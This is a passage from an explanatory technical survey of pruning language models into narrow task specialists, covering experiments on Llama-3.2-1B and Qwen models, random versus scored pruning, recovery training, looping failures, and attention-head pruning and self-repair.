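| 90% | 90% | 1% | 10% |

After pruning the model, Michaud and colleagues trained it on Python for up to 20,000 steps to recover its performance, according to the notes they published with their data. They masked the gradients so that the removed weights stayed at zero. The model with 50% of its neurons and 20% of its residual dimensions removed returned to the original loss of about 1.3 nats per token at step 5,365. At that loss, the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 27%.

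That result doesn't show that pruning was harmless, because the general model used for comparison had no extra training on these Python files. If the researchers had trained the unpruned model for the same 5,365 steps, its loss would probably have fallen below 1.3. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore be ordinary specialisation, which would have happened without pruning. Subtracting the unpruned model's loss after the same training from the pruned model's loss would give a fairer estimate of the harm from pruning, but the paper doesn't report the unpruned model's loss after that training.

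### Pruning first or applying group lasso first

Michaud and colleagues also tried the group lasso penalty that had worked well in the parity networks. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on Python for 70,000 steps with the penalty on its neurons, at strengths of 0.0003, 0.0005 and 0.001. The penalty made the loss rise more slowly as neurons were pruned, but the loss was slightly higher to begin with.

Michaud and colleagues pruned the penalised networks to sparsities of 30%, 63% and 80%, then restored the lost performance with recovery training. But a network that had never had the penalty also recovered quickly, even though pruning had damaged it much more. They concluded that pruning immediately and then doing recovery training "seems to be more efficient", and used this method for the rest of their experiments with language models.

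Computing time helps explain the choice. Each group lasso run took three days on a single A100 graphics processor, and recovery training took another day. Group lasso trains the full network for most of that time, and its penalty shrinks the weights of useful neurons along with useless ones. If a day of recovery training can repair the damage from crude pruning, three days of group lasso beforehand may not be worthwhile.

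Group lasso might have done better with other settings. The penalised training used a learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) of 0.000002, while the released recovery runs used 0.00005, 25 times higher. At a low learning rate, weights take longer to shrink and the network is slower to move its computation into fewer neurons. The digit experiment had already shown how much the settings matter for this method.

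The choice of pruning method also matters for narrowing. In the parity networks, long training with group lasso erased the off-target skill, while greedy pruning often did not. For Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers chose between the methods by their performance on Python and the work required, so they did not take into account any advantage group lasso had in removing the model's other skills.

### The comparison with distillation

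To test whether pruning was worthwhile, Michaud and colleagues trained Llama-style networks from scratch on Python in nine sizes, ranging from 23 million to 1.6 billion parameters. They also trained networks by distillation, with Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher and a temperature of 2. Training from scratch took 100,000 steps, each with 64 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, or at most 6.6 billion tokens in total.

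Michaud and colleagues then compared how much data each method needed to reach a given loss on Python with a given number of parameters. Pruning needed much less than either alternative. They call this finding tentative. They did not adjust the training settings to the size of the network, so their models probably fall short of what each method could achieve, and better settings could help some methods more than others.

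The data count also leaves out the training of the general model. According to the model card for the copy that Michaud and colleagues pruned, NousResearch's *Llama 3.2 1B*, Meta trained the model on up to 9 trillion tokens, nearly 1,400 times as many as the networks trained from scratch received. This took 370,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. An engineer who downloads the model for free doesn't have to repeat that training. The researchers limit their conclusion to people who already have access to a general model, and their experiment gives no reason to train one just to prune it.

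The experiment also doesn't cleanly compare pruning with distillation, because Llama-3.2-1B was itself made using both. Meta pruned Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the smaller model on the outputs of the 8B and 70B models to recover performance (*Llama 3.2*, 2024). The pruned Python models therefore inherited the benefits of an enormous amount of distillation, while the students started from random weights. This means the experiment mostly measures the value of starting from a trained model. It doesn't show that imitating a teacher is a poor way to train, and an engineer could use distillation during recovery training, as Meta did.

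Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, ran a comparison that does include the parent model's data. They trained a network with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens of general text, pruned it by half, and retrained the result on another 50 billion. They compared it with networks of the same final shape that they trained from scratch, either on the 50 billion tokens alone or on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on eight benchmarks of common sense, science and reading:

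| What pruning removed (method) | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron-depth) | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Residual dimensions and neurons (Minitron-width) | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| Residual dimensions and neurons (Sheared LLaMA) | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Attention heads and neurons (FLAP) | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
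| Single weights (Wanda) | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |

Pruning wins easily if only the retraining data count, as in Michaud and colleagues' comparison. If all the data count, the result depends on the method. Minitron-width and Sheared LLaMA remove the same kinds of component as Michaud and colleagues did, but one comes out about a point ahead and the other about a point behind. Pruning therefore looks like a very good use of an existing general model, but roughly a draw if the engineer has to train one first.

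The advantage of pruning in these experiments also shrank at higher sparsity. When Xu, Lu and colleagues removed about 81% of the network, the pruned model did no better than one trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens. Several of the Python models had even more removed. But 50 billion tokens is a lot of retraining, and pruning helps most when retraining is short, so heavy pruning may still be useful to someone with little data. The benchmarks also tested general ability, and a model might still do well on a single narrow task after heavier pruning.

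### Random pruning did as well as scored pruning

The most surprising result in the Llama experiments is that, after recovery training, a model pruned at random did about as well as one pruned by attribution score. Michaud and colleagues compared the two at 50% neuron and 20% residual sparsity. The randomly pruned model did worse at first, but the gap closed during recovery training. At step 5,365, when the model pruned by score first matched the original's loss of about 1.3 nats, the randomly pruned one was at 1.301. A difference of 0.001 nats changes the typical probability of the right token by a tenth of a percent.

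The scores, computed from 1,024 Python documents, were meant to identify the parts of the network that matter for Python. After moderate retraining, using them had made almost no difference, which is a problem for anyone who wants to make a narrow model.

Michaud and colleagues interpret the result as further evidence that skills are nonlocal. If every neuron contributes a little to Python and a little to everything else, there is no separate set of "Python" neurons to keep, and any half of the network is about as good as any other. They cite work by Bricken and colleagues, who found that a language model's interpretable features are spread widely over its neurons. However, Michaud and colleagues note that there might be Python neurons that attribution pruning can't identify.

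The qualification matters because some of the scores were inaccurate. On a single batch of Python documents, the attribution scores correlated fairly well with the true ablation scores for neurons but hardly at all for residual dimensions (log correlations of 0.80 and 0.05). In effect, the "scored" model had therefore also lost an almost random selection of residual dimensions.

The assumption of constant slopes is reasonable for a neuron, which makes one small contribution in one layer. It probably fails for residual dimensions because removing one changes the input of every layer, and each layer then passes altered results to the next.

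Bad scores can't be the whole explanation, though, because the neuron scores were fairly good. Their correlation of 0.80 means they account for about 64% of the variation in the logarithm of the true scores. If half of the neurons had been clearly unimportant for Python, these scores should have found most of them. The scored model's early lead also shows that they were useful. An explanation has to account for why they stopped mattering after a few thousand steps.

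A simple explanation is that recovery training can rebuild what pruning destroys. Predicting Python, unlike computing a long parity, involves many small regularities that a network can learn gradually, and even the small networks trained from random weights learned to do it. If recovery used the same batch size as training from scratch, its 5,365 steps supplied about 350 million tokens of Python. With 40% of the feed-forward weights and 80% of the attention weights remaining, a randomly pruned model may have had plenty of capacity to relearn Python, even if the original model had kept that skill in a distinct group of neurons.

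The final losses are therefore consistent with a Python skill that is spread throughout the model or one that is concentrated but easy to repair. The losses right after pruning are better evidence of where the skill was, and the scored model's was lower. This suggests that some neurons mattered more than others for Python, though the difference was too small to last through retraining.

The researchers computed the attribution scores on Python alone, so even a perfect score would not have identified neurons specific to Python. Neurons that help the model with every kind of text get high scores, as do neurons that help only with Python. To look for Python-specific neurons, the researchers would also have had to score the same neurons on other text and compare the results.

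### Other evidence on scores and retraining

An earlier paper, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Randomness in LLM Pruning* (Xu, Jiayao and colleagues, 2025), also found that removing random components from a language model is a surprisingly good baseline, particularly when the pruning is light. Combining random grouping of neurons with a simple measure of activation strength gave results comparable to those of gradient-based methods and was up to 50 times faster. Since random pruning works best at low sparsity, it might fall behind at the 80% to 95% sparsity that Michaud and colleagues used in their other experiments. The random run in their released data covers only the combination of 50% and 20%.

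Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, offer much broader evidence that retraining makes the choice of score less important. They removed single weights instead of whole components, zeroing two in every group of four. One method removed the smallest weights. Another, Wanda, also factored in the strength of the signal each weight receives. They then repaired the model one block at a time, training each block to reproduce the original model's activations on a small sample of text.

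Removing the smallest weights from Qwen-2.5-7B left it with an average accuracy of 41.2%, against 59.2% after pruning with Wanda. The repair brought both pruned models to 61.5%, undoing nearly all of the much greater damage caused by the first, cruder method.

The size of the model made a difference, however. After the repair, Wanda was still ahead by 43.1% to 39.3% in Qwen-2.5-0.5B and by 55.3% to 51.3% in the three-billion-parameter version. Llama-3.2-1B lies between these two in size, yet the better score didn't keep an advantage there. The longer retraining may explain this, since Wagner and colleagues used only 256 text samples for their repairs. A single narrow task may also be easier to restore than broad ability. Removing the smallest weights also differs from removing random ones, so the two studies don't show how much a score helps in general.

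There is also evidence that inherited weights can still matter after long retraining. In the table above, the network shape that FLAP produced scored 57.7% when trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens, the worst of the five. Yet the pruned model with that shape reached 66.5%, the best result of any method that removed whole components. Removing layers gave a better shape (60.7% from scratch) but a worse pruned model (64.4%). So what pruning preserved still made a difference after 50 billion tokens, over a hundred times as many as Michaud and colleagues probably used to reach step 5,365. The methods differ in what they remove as well as in how they choose it, and the study includes no random baseline, but the results are evidence against the idea that enough retraining makes every pruned network equally good.

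A useful follow-up would repeat the random comparison on Llama-3.2-1B, pruning only neurons, at several sparsity levels and with more than one random selection. This would remove the unreliable residual scores from the comparison and show whether random pruning keeps up when there is less spare capacity.

### Skills outside Python

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the digit networks or the Python models outside the target task, so it is unknown whether any of these models is fully narrow, meaning that it has lost its other abilities. The pruned Python models are smaller than the original and good at predicting Python, but they may or may not have lost its knowledge of French, chemistry or medicine.

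The loss on Python is a poor guide to these other skills. In *Rethinking the Value of Training-Free Structured Pruning of LLMs*, pruning without retraining barely affected some tasks and severely damaged others, even when it removed little of the model. Measuring only one of the barely affected tasks would have missed the damage to the others.

The random-pruning result adds a reason for doubt, because if removing random components preserves Python as well as removing the lowest-scoring ones, the scores may not separate Python from the model's other skills. The pruned model would then have a weaker version of every skill, and any narrowing would come mainly from recovery training on Python. That training could make the model worse at other things through catastrophic forgetting, but the work on unlearning suggests that the lost skills may be easy to restore with a little more training.

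Recovery training on Python might even preserve some skills that an engineer would like to remove. Python files contain English comments, numbers, web addresses and scientific calculations. A model that predicts them well needs some English and some knowledge of the subjects that programmers write about. A Python data set therefore covers much more than the programming language, and the loss averages over all of it.

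Michaud and colleagues already have much of what a relearning test would need. Their networks trained from scratch on Python could serve as a baseline because they were not trained on general text. A researcher could take one of these networks and a pruned model with about the same number of parameters and the same loss on Python, then briefly train both on medical text, for example. If the pruned model learned much faster, it must have kept useful medical knowledge, or at least general language ability, from its earlier training. Training both models on unrelated new material as well would help distinguish retained medical knowledge from general language ability.

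### Many circuits or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end their paper by asking why general models are general. One possibility is that a model has learned many circuits, each for a different kind of task. If so, an engineer should in principle be able to transfer the circuits for one task to a small model that performs it just as well. Untangling the circuits might be hard, but most of the general model would be unnecessary for that task.

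Alternatively, the model's intelligence may come from a single algorithm that it applies to programming, medicine and everything else. A narrow model as strong as the general one in its field would then need the whole algorithm. The engineer could remove facts about other subjects, but the part that takes the most compute would have to stay, and with it much of the model's ability to learn other tasks. Michaud and colleagues hope that the computation for any particular task reduces to something simpler, but they present this as an open question.

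Random pruning doesn't decide between these views, although it may seem to favour a unified algorithm. Where a computation is located doesn't determine how many tasks share it. If a model had thousands of separate circuits, each spread thinly over all its neurons, random pruning would weaken them all about equally. A single algorithm with some redundancy could survive the same pruning.

An intermediate possibility is that the model may have a common core with specialised additions. This would fit Li and Subramani's finding that some components appear in the circuits of all six of their tasks. Pruning could then remove the additions for unwanted tasks, and the saving would depend on the size of the core.

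The two views imply different limits on pruning. If tasks have their own circuits, the smallest network that performs a task without loss should be much smaller than the general model, and its size should vary a lot between tasks. If the model relies mostly on a unified algorithm, pruning should reach a similar limit for every demanding task. To test this, researchers would have to prune the same model for many different tasks and record how much they can remove before performance on each one starts to fall.

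Average loss on Python is not a very demanding measure. Much of a Python file, such as indentation, closing brackets and variable names that have already appeared, is easy to predict. A pruned model could match the original's average while doing worse on the few tokens that depend on understanding what the program does. Testing whether the models can write working programs would reveal more, as would pruning a stronger model. The base version of Llama-3.2-1B scores only 32.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, so it may have had little general reasoning ability to lose.

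## Qwen mathematics and coding models with neurons removed

Michaud and colleagues scored the neurons of Llama-3.2-1B on Python text alone. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues compared each neuron's activity on the target task with its activity on unrelated tasks, which they call distractors. They pruned four Qwen2.5 models, two for mathematics and two for programming, each with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

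### A score from two kinds of text

The target text for the mathematics models was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For the coding models it was requests for Python programs. Both had the same distractors, which were questions about a passage of text and everyday conversation. Siam and colleagues ran 800 prompts from each data set through the models and averaged the absolute activation of every feed-forward neuron over each prompt. The selectivity score of neuron $n$ is

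$$S_n = \frac{\mu_{\text{target},n}-\mu_{\text{distractor},n}}{\sigma_n+\epsilon}$$

where the two $\mu$ are the neuron's mean activations on target and distractor prompts, $\sigma_n$ is its standard deviation over all the prompts, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on mathematics and 0.2 on the distractors, with a standard deviation of 0.4, scores 1. A negative score means that the neuron is more active on the distractors.

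The score is cheap because it needs no gradients, but it measures activity, not importance. It ignores both the loss and the neuron's out-weights.

Siam and colleagues then deleted between 5% and 35% of the neurons in every layer, starting with the lowest-scoring, and left the attention heads unchanged. Cutting every layer equally kept the layers the same width. Most neurons in the early layers favoured the distractors, while those in the middle layers tended to favour the target. An equal cut therefore starts removing neurons that favour the target sooner in the middle layers than in the early ones, which may lose accuracy that a more flexible cut would preserve.

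### Accuracy before and after retraining

Recovery training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and trains only a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two much thinner matrices. The training data were about 7,500 GSM8K problems or 7,000 programming examples. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after retraining. The coding test was HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with one attempt at each.

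| Neurons removed | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 1.5B | Coding, 7B | Coding, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.47 | 84.0 | 85.37 | 62.80 |
| 10% | 92.19 → 92.57 | 82.11 → 82.18 | 79.27 → 82.32 | 45.12 → 50.61 |
| 20% | 85.67 → 88.25 | 68.92 → 74.37 | 65.85 → 78.05 | 32.93 → 44.51 |
| 35% | 57.85 → 73.84 | 22.37 → 51.25 | 43.29 → 68.29 | 6.71 → 31.10 |

The larger models tolerated pruning better. At 35% sparsity, retraining regained 43% to 59% of the lost accuracy, so every model stayed well below its original level. The savings were moderate, with the 7B models using 26% less memory and generating text 19% faster at that sparsity.

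Siam and colleagues place a threshold at 15–20% sparsity, beyond which accuracy falls faster and the models often fail to stop generating. The accuracy figures fit this only loosely. The small coding model lost 15 points when the first 5% of its neurons were removed, while the large mathematics model's accuracy fell most steeply between 25% and 30% sparsity, from 82.87 to 68.69.

A different kind of retraining might have recovered more. In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed about 30% of the parameters of Qwen3-4B-Instruct by narrowing its layers, which cut its GSM8K accuracy from 88.02% to 2.81%. Distillation from the original model on fixed texts raised accuracy to 47.76%. When the pruned model instead wrote its own answers and learned from the original's probabilities at every token, accuracy reached 69.75%. This method trains the pruned model on the situations its own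 mistakes lead to.

Before retraining, selective pruning beat two random selections in all four models at every sparsity level, so the score contains useful information. It is unknown whether this advantage would remain after retraining, because Siam and colleagues report no retraining of the randomly pruned models. In Llama-3.2-1B, scored pruning lost its advantage after retraining.

### Reverse pruning

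Siam and colleagues also reversed the pruning order, removing the most selective neurons first. The models came close to failure with about 5% removed and lost the target task completely near 10%, often producing meaningless text. Yet their outputs on the distractor tasks stayed fairly similar to those of the original models. Ordinary selective pruning instead damaged the distractor tasks most, while performance on the target task declined gradually.

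This is good evidence against complete sharing. If every neuron mattered equally to all tasks, pruning either end of the ranking would have the same effect. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) found a similar pattern with more demanding off-target tests. Removing math-specific parameters sharply reduced math performance, while scores on MMLU and RACE, a reading-comprehension exam, stayed comparatively stable.

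The distractor test was lenient because it measured how similar each output was to the original model's output, not whether it was correct. If the original model gave the year of a treaty as 1848 and the pruned model wrote the same sentence with 1849, the similarity would probably stay high even though the new answer was wrong.

The collapse also doesn't show that the top 10% of neurons contain the whole skill, since they may be necessary without being sufficient. They are also unusually active on mathematical text, so zeroing them changes the signals there more than zeroing less active neurons would. Removing a group that is equally active on that text but less selective for it would show how much of the collapse comes from activity alone.

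### Neurons that both tasks use

The more serious problem for narrowing is that a difference between two activations says nothing about their size. Siam and colleagues give the example of two neurons:

| Neuron | Activation on the target | Activation on the distractors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

If neurons A and B have equal standard deviations, they get the same score, so pruning is as likely to remove A as B, although A is five times as active on the target task. In another of the paper's examples, pruning may remove a neuron with activations of 0.6 and 0.9 before one with 0.2 and 0.4, because the difference between its activations is larger, even though it is three times as active on the target task.

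As pruning continues, it removes more neurons like A, which Siam and colleagues think contributes to the accelerating loss of accuracy. Entanglement would also appear in such neurons. An engineer whose priority is to preserve mathematics should keep A, while one who mainly wants to remove the distractor skill has more reason to delete A than B. The selectivity score merges two quantities into one, so engineers would need separate scores for the two tasks to make this choice.

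### Mathematics and code

How separable a skill looks also depends on what researchers compare it with. Reading a passage and making small talk are very different from solving equations. Siam and colleagues left code out of the distractors for the mathematics models, and mathematics out of those for the coding models, because earlier work suggested the two skills share structure. The study therefore doesn't test whether mathematics and coding, the pair most likely to be entangled, can be separated.

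*Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) tested mathematics and code in other models. Masking the neurons selective for code lowered GSM8K accuracy more than masking the same number of random neurons did, by 17.3 percentage points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 24.0 in Llama-3.2-3B and 16.0 in Mistral-7B. GSM8K's math problems are written in ordinary English, so vocabulary shared with code probably doesn't explain the drops.

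In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the 0.1% of neurons most important to each of 46 tasks in six models, then replaced those neurons' activations with activations from a slightly altered problem. Arithmetic, logic and code formed one group, called formal reasoning. Disrupting the neurons for one formal task lowered accuracy by an average of 32.0% on the group's other tasks, but by only 3.0% on language, social and physical reasoning tasks. It may therefore be easy to remove small talk from a mathematics model but hard to remove programming without harming its mathematics.

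The set of shared neurons may be small. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the neurons for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems overlap most when researchers take only the top 50 to 100 per layer. Lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one form. Pruning could in principle remove these specific neurons and keep the shared ones, but the shared ones would remain available to anyone who wanted to retrain the removed skill.

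Entanglement also varies between models. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), removing Python-specific neurons reduced Llama-3.1-8B's JavaScript performance by 77.6% but had a negligible effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's.

### Failures to stop

Pruned models often repeated symbols or phrases and never produced the token that ends an answer. Siam and colleagues call these failures "traps" and distinguish two types. In one, the model solves the problem, gives its answer and then starts to loop; in the other, it starts producing nonsense before it has finished reasoning.

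As neurons were removed, the large mathematics model lost the ability to stop generating before it lost the ability to solve problems. Loops appeared in 0.45% of its outputs before pruning, 27.52% at 20% sparsity and 99.7% at 30%. At 30% it still solved 68.69% of the problems, so at least 68% of its outputs contained a correct answer followed by a loop. A simple rule that ends generation after the final answer fixes such cases without training.

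One possible reason is that Siam and colleagues recorded activations only while the models read prompts. Neurons that help to end an answer may do little at that stage, so the score was unlikely to identify them. Conversational answers also have to end, so a score based on differences would not protect these neurons even if activations were recorded at the right moment.

Siam and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and this probably made matters worse. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) found heavy repetition in 26.6% of a Llama model's greedy outputs before pruning and in 63.1% after pruning and fine-tuning. With random sampling among the likelier tokens, the figures were 5.9% and 12.4%.

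The analysis separates the chance of entering a loop from the chance $\rho$ of staying in it at each step. The probability that a loop lasts $\ell$ more steps is at most about $\rho^{\ell}$. For another 100 tokens, this limit is 0.6% if $\rho$ is 0.95 and 37% if $\rho$ is 0.99. A small change in the model's probabilities can therefore cause a large rise in repetition. The change is even more abrupt with greedy decoding, because the model never stops as long as some other token is slightly more probable than the one that ends the answer.

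The ability to stop generating text was not always the first to fail. At 35% sparsity, the large coding model had lost about half of its HumanEval score but looped on only 13% of prompts, so most of its failures must have had another cause. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that removing a single layer can damage arithmetic itself. On questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", their pruned models often got even the first token of the answer wrong, before any loop could develop.

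Retraining also restored the ability to stop generating more fully than the ability to program. In the small coding model at 35% sparsity, LoRA reduced loops from 92% to 1.5%, but HumanEval accuracy recovered to only 31.10%, half the original level.

### Context, decision and format neurons

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SKIM*, split a skill into parts more systematically. They studied agents, which are language models that carry out requests by calling software tools. An agent has to write the name of a function and its arguments in a strict format, and many systems enforce that format with a grammar that blocks any invalid token. The researchers sorted the tokens into three categories:

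- Context tokens are the parts of the prompt that describe the tools and the user's request.
- Decision tokens are the points in the output where the model has a real choice, such as which function to call.
- Format tokens are the brackets, quotation marks and other output that the grammar dictates.

A neuron counted as specialised if one category accounted for at least 60% of its mean squared activation, summed across categories. In Hammer2.1-3B, a model trained to call tools, zeroing the context neurons lowered accuracy on two benchmarks by 13.8 to 21.5 points, and zeroing the decision neurons lowered it by 20.4 to 22.8 points. Zeroing the format neurons left accuracy within about four points of the result for zeroing equally many random neurons.

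The format neurons looked dispensable because the grammar already enforced the format. SKIM, the pruning method Choi and colleagues built on this finding, gives activations on format tokens a fifth of the weight of those on other tokens. It then retrains the pruned model to match the original's probabilities among the tokens the grammar allows. With half of the prunable units of Qwen3.5-2B removed, the SKIM-pruned model scored 64.5% on a tool-calling benchmark, compared with 56.2% for the best competing method and 85.9% for the unpruned model. Without the grammar, the SKIM-pruned model scored 0.4%.

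A comparison at 25% sparsity suggests that much of the model's ability to format was still recoverable after pruning, and that the retraining method largely determined whether it came back. After SKIM's own retraining, the pruned model scored 80.8% with the grammar and 0.0% without it. After ordinary distillation, the same pruned model scored 70.0% with the grammar and 54.0% without it.

### Models that were already specialists

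Siam and colleagues pruned models that further training had already specialised in mathematics or code, which may be easier than cutting a narrow model out of a general one. In Hammer2.1-3B, 15.7% of the feed-forward neurons specialised in decisions, compared with 6.8% in the general-purpose Qwen3.5-2B. Choi and colleagues suggest that training on tool calls turned mixed neurons into specialised ones. The two models also differ in size and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

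Specialising a model in mathematics may not concentrate the skill in a few components. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) fine-tuned a small general model, Pythia-410M, on three subjects and copied the activations of individual components from each specialist back into the original. Copying activations from just five of the 408 attention heads and feed-forward blocks recovered over 90% of the improvement on MMLU and on biomedical questions, but only 34% on GSM8K. Improvement was measured as the gain in the probability of the reference answer, including the token that ends it. That token accounted for 89% of the gain on MMLU and about 60% on the biomedical questions, but 6% on GSM8K. Learning to solve word problems therefore seems to change many more components than learning when to end an answer.

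Each accuracy figure from Siam and colleagues also comes from a single run, so small differences are the least reliable. After retraining, the small coding model solved 84 problems at 15% sparsity and 80 at 5%. The researchers take this as a sign that moderately pruned models can surpass lightly pruned ones, but another training run could easily reverse the result.

They also didn't try to retrain the distractor skills, so the study doesn't show whether selective pruning removed those skills or only disrupted them. Low accuracy alone can't settle the question, as other results from Zhang and colleagues show. After they removed 4 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it solved 49.0% of GSM8K problems in one attempt but 91.2% in at least one of 64 attempts, so it could still solve many of the problems it failed on a single attempt. In a separate experiment with nine layers removed, retraining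 on a mixture of subjects brought GSM8K accuracy to 62.70%, but only to 8.04% when the mixture contained no mathematics. Leaving out mathematics also lowered the HumanEval score from 43.90% to 28.66%. An engineer can therefore keep an unwanted skill weak by omitting it from recovery training, but this may also limit the recovery of a related skill that the narrow model needs.

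## Removing whole attention heads and layers

A language model usually has only a few hundred attention heads and a few dozen layers, so researchers can remove each one in turn and measure the effect directly. But Li and Subramani found that these larger components separate skills less well than neurons do.

### Head pruning in 2019

Two papers from May 2019 showed that transformers can work without many of their heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) studied an English-to-French translation model and BERT, an early language model with 144 heads, fine-tuned to judge how two sentences relate logically. They first zeroed one head at a time. In the translation model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, only 8 of the 96 heads significantly affected translation quality when zeroed. For four of those eight, zeroing the head improved quality.

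To remove many heads together, they ranked them with a gradient score. They multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a switch $\xi_h$, normally set to 1, and computed

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

This is the version of the attribution score that Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues used, applied to heads. Without retraining, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance dropped sharply. So most heads could not be removed together, even though almost any one of them could be removed alone. Ranking heads by $I_h$ also worked better than ranking them by the measured effect of removing each one alone.

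Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, examined what the important heads in a translation model do. To measure importance, they traced the score of the model's chosen word backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the neurons that had contributed to it. The heads that received the largest shares often had recognisable roles. Some attended to the neighbouring word at least 90% of the time, others linked verbs to their subjects or objects, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

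Voita and colleagues then pruned the 48 encoder heads during further training. They gave each head a gate and added a penalty on the expected number of open gates, which closed the gates of less useful heads. The full English-to-Russian model scored about 30 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and removing 38 heads lowered its score by only 0.15 points. In a model trained on subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered the score by 0.25 points. The heads with recognisable roles were pruned last.

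These results suggested that a few specialised heads account for most of a model's performance. A later theoretical study, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), reaches a similar result for a simplified attention model, in which pruning must keep about one head for each hidden feature of the data. If general language models worked this way, an engineer could make a narrow model by finding the heads for one skill and deleting the rest.

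But the 2019 papers tested each model only on the task it had been trained or fine-tuned for. The removed heads were redundant for that task, but this doesn't show that other heads serve other skills. Voita and colleagues also found that heads' roles changed during pruning, and some positional heads began to track grammar as well. So knowing which heads perform a role in the full model doesn't reliably show which heads can perform it after pruning.

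### Self-repair

Some of this compensation happens immediately, without any training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a seven-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They compared two measures of a layer's importance:

- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with every other layer held fixed.
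- The total effect is the change in that score when the researchers replace the layer's output and let later layers respond.

For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large because later layers also lose an input they may need. When McGrath and colleagues disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

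Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They measured it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the prediction improved.

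Part of the repair happens because the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size just before producing its output. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the remaining contributions are larger after the division. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of self-repair.

Self-repair makes an ablation score understate how much the intact network uses a head. The low score is still accurate if an engineer removes only that head, because other heads continue to compensate for it in the pruned model. But those heads now matter more than their original scores suggest, so, as with duplicate neurons, the engineer has to rescore before the next removal. McGrath and colleagues warn against automatically ranking components by their total effect. Self-repair can also keep an unwanted skill working after the engineer removes the head that contributes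 most to it.

### Heads whose removal helps

Self-repair has limits. Bair and colleagues found small sets of heads whose removal badly damages one skill and largely spares unrelated ones. Pruning a skill such as coding could therefore target heads as well as feed-forward neurons. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) instead looked for a few heads whose removal improves performance on a task.

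They used three language models with about three billion parameters and 576 to 672 heads each. For each task, they zeroed every head separately and kept the ten whose removal helped most. They then tested every combination of up to three of these ten, chose the best, and measured its effect on new questions. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after removal:

| Task | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
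|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.4 → 83.5 | 89.5 → 90.9 | 68.0 → 74.3 |
| Python problems (MBPP) | 50.4 → 52.0 | 60.4 → 62.2 | 47.8 → 53.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 82.6 → 84.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 81.3 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 75.8 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 71.6 → 73.8 |

Accuracy rose in all twelve cases, though some gains are too small to mean much individually. The 1.6-point gain on MBPP, for example, is 8 more problems solved out of 500. The largest gains, on arithmetic, are much harder to attribute to chance.

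Greedy pruning with absolute scores would tend to keep these heads, even though the model does better on the target task without them. Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy only on the task they chose the heads for, so their experiments don't show whether other tasks suffered.

### Three features and three heads

To explain how successful training could produce a harmful head, Nguyen and colleagues analysed a very small attention model. Its inputs contain three features, U, V and W. Each is 1 or −1 with equal probability when present, and 0 when absent. The model learns two tasks:

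| Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | U, V, 0 | $bV$ |
| B | U, 0, W | $aU + cW$ |

The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive constants. U is useful in task B but only a distraction in task A. The model's prediction is a weighted sum, $w_U U + w_V V + w_W W$, with the same weights for both tasks. Its average squared errors are therefore

$$R_A = w_U^2 + (w_V-b)^2$$

$$R_B = (w_U-a)^2 + (w_W-c)^2$$

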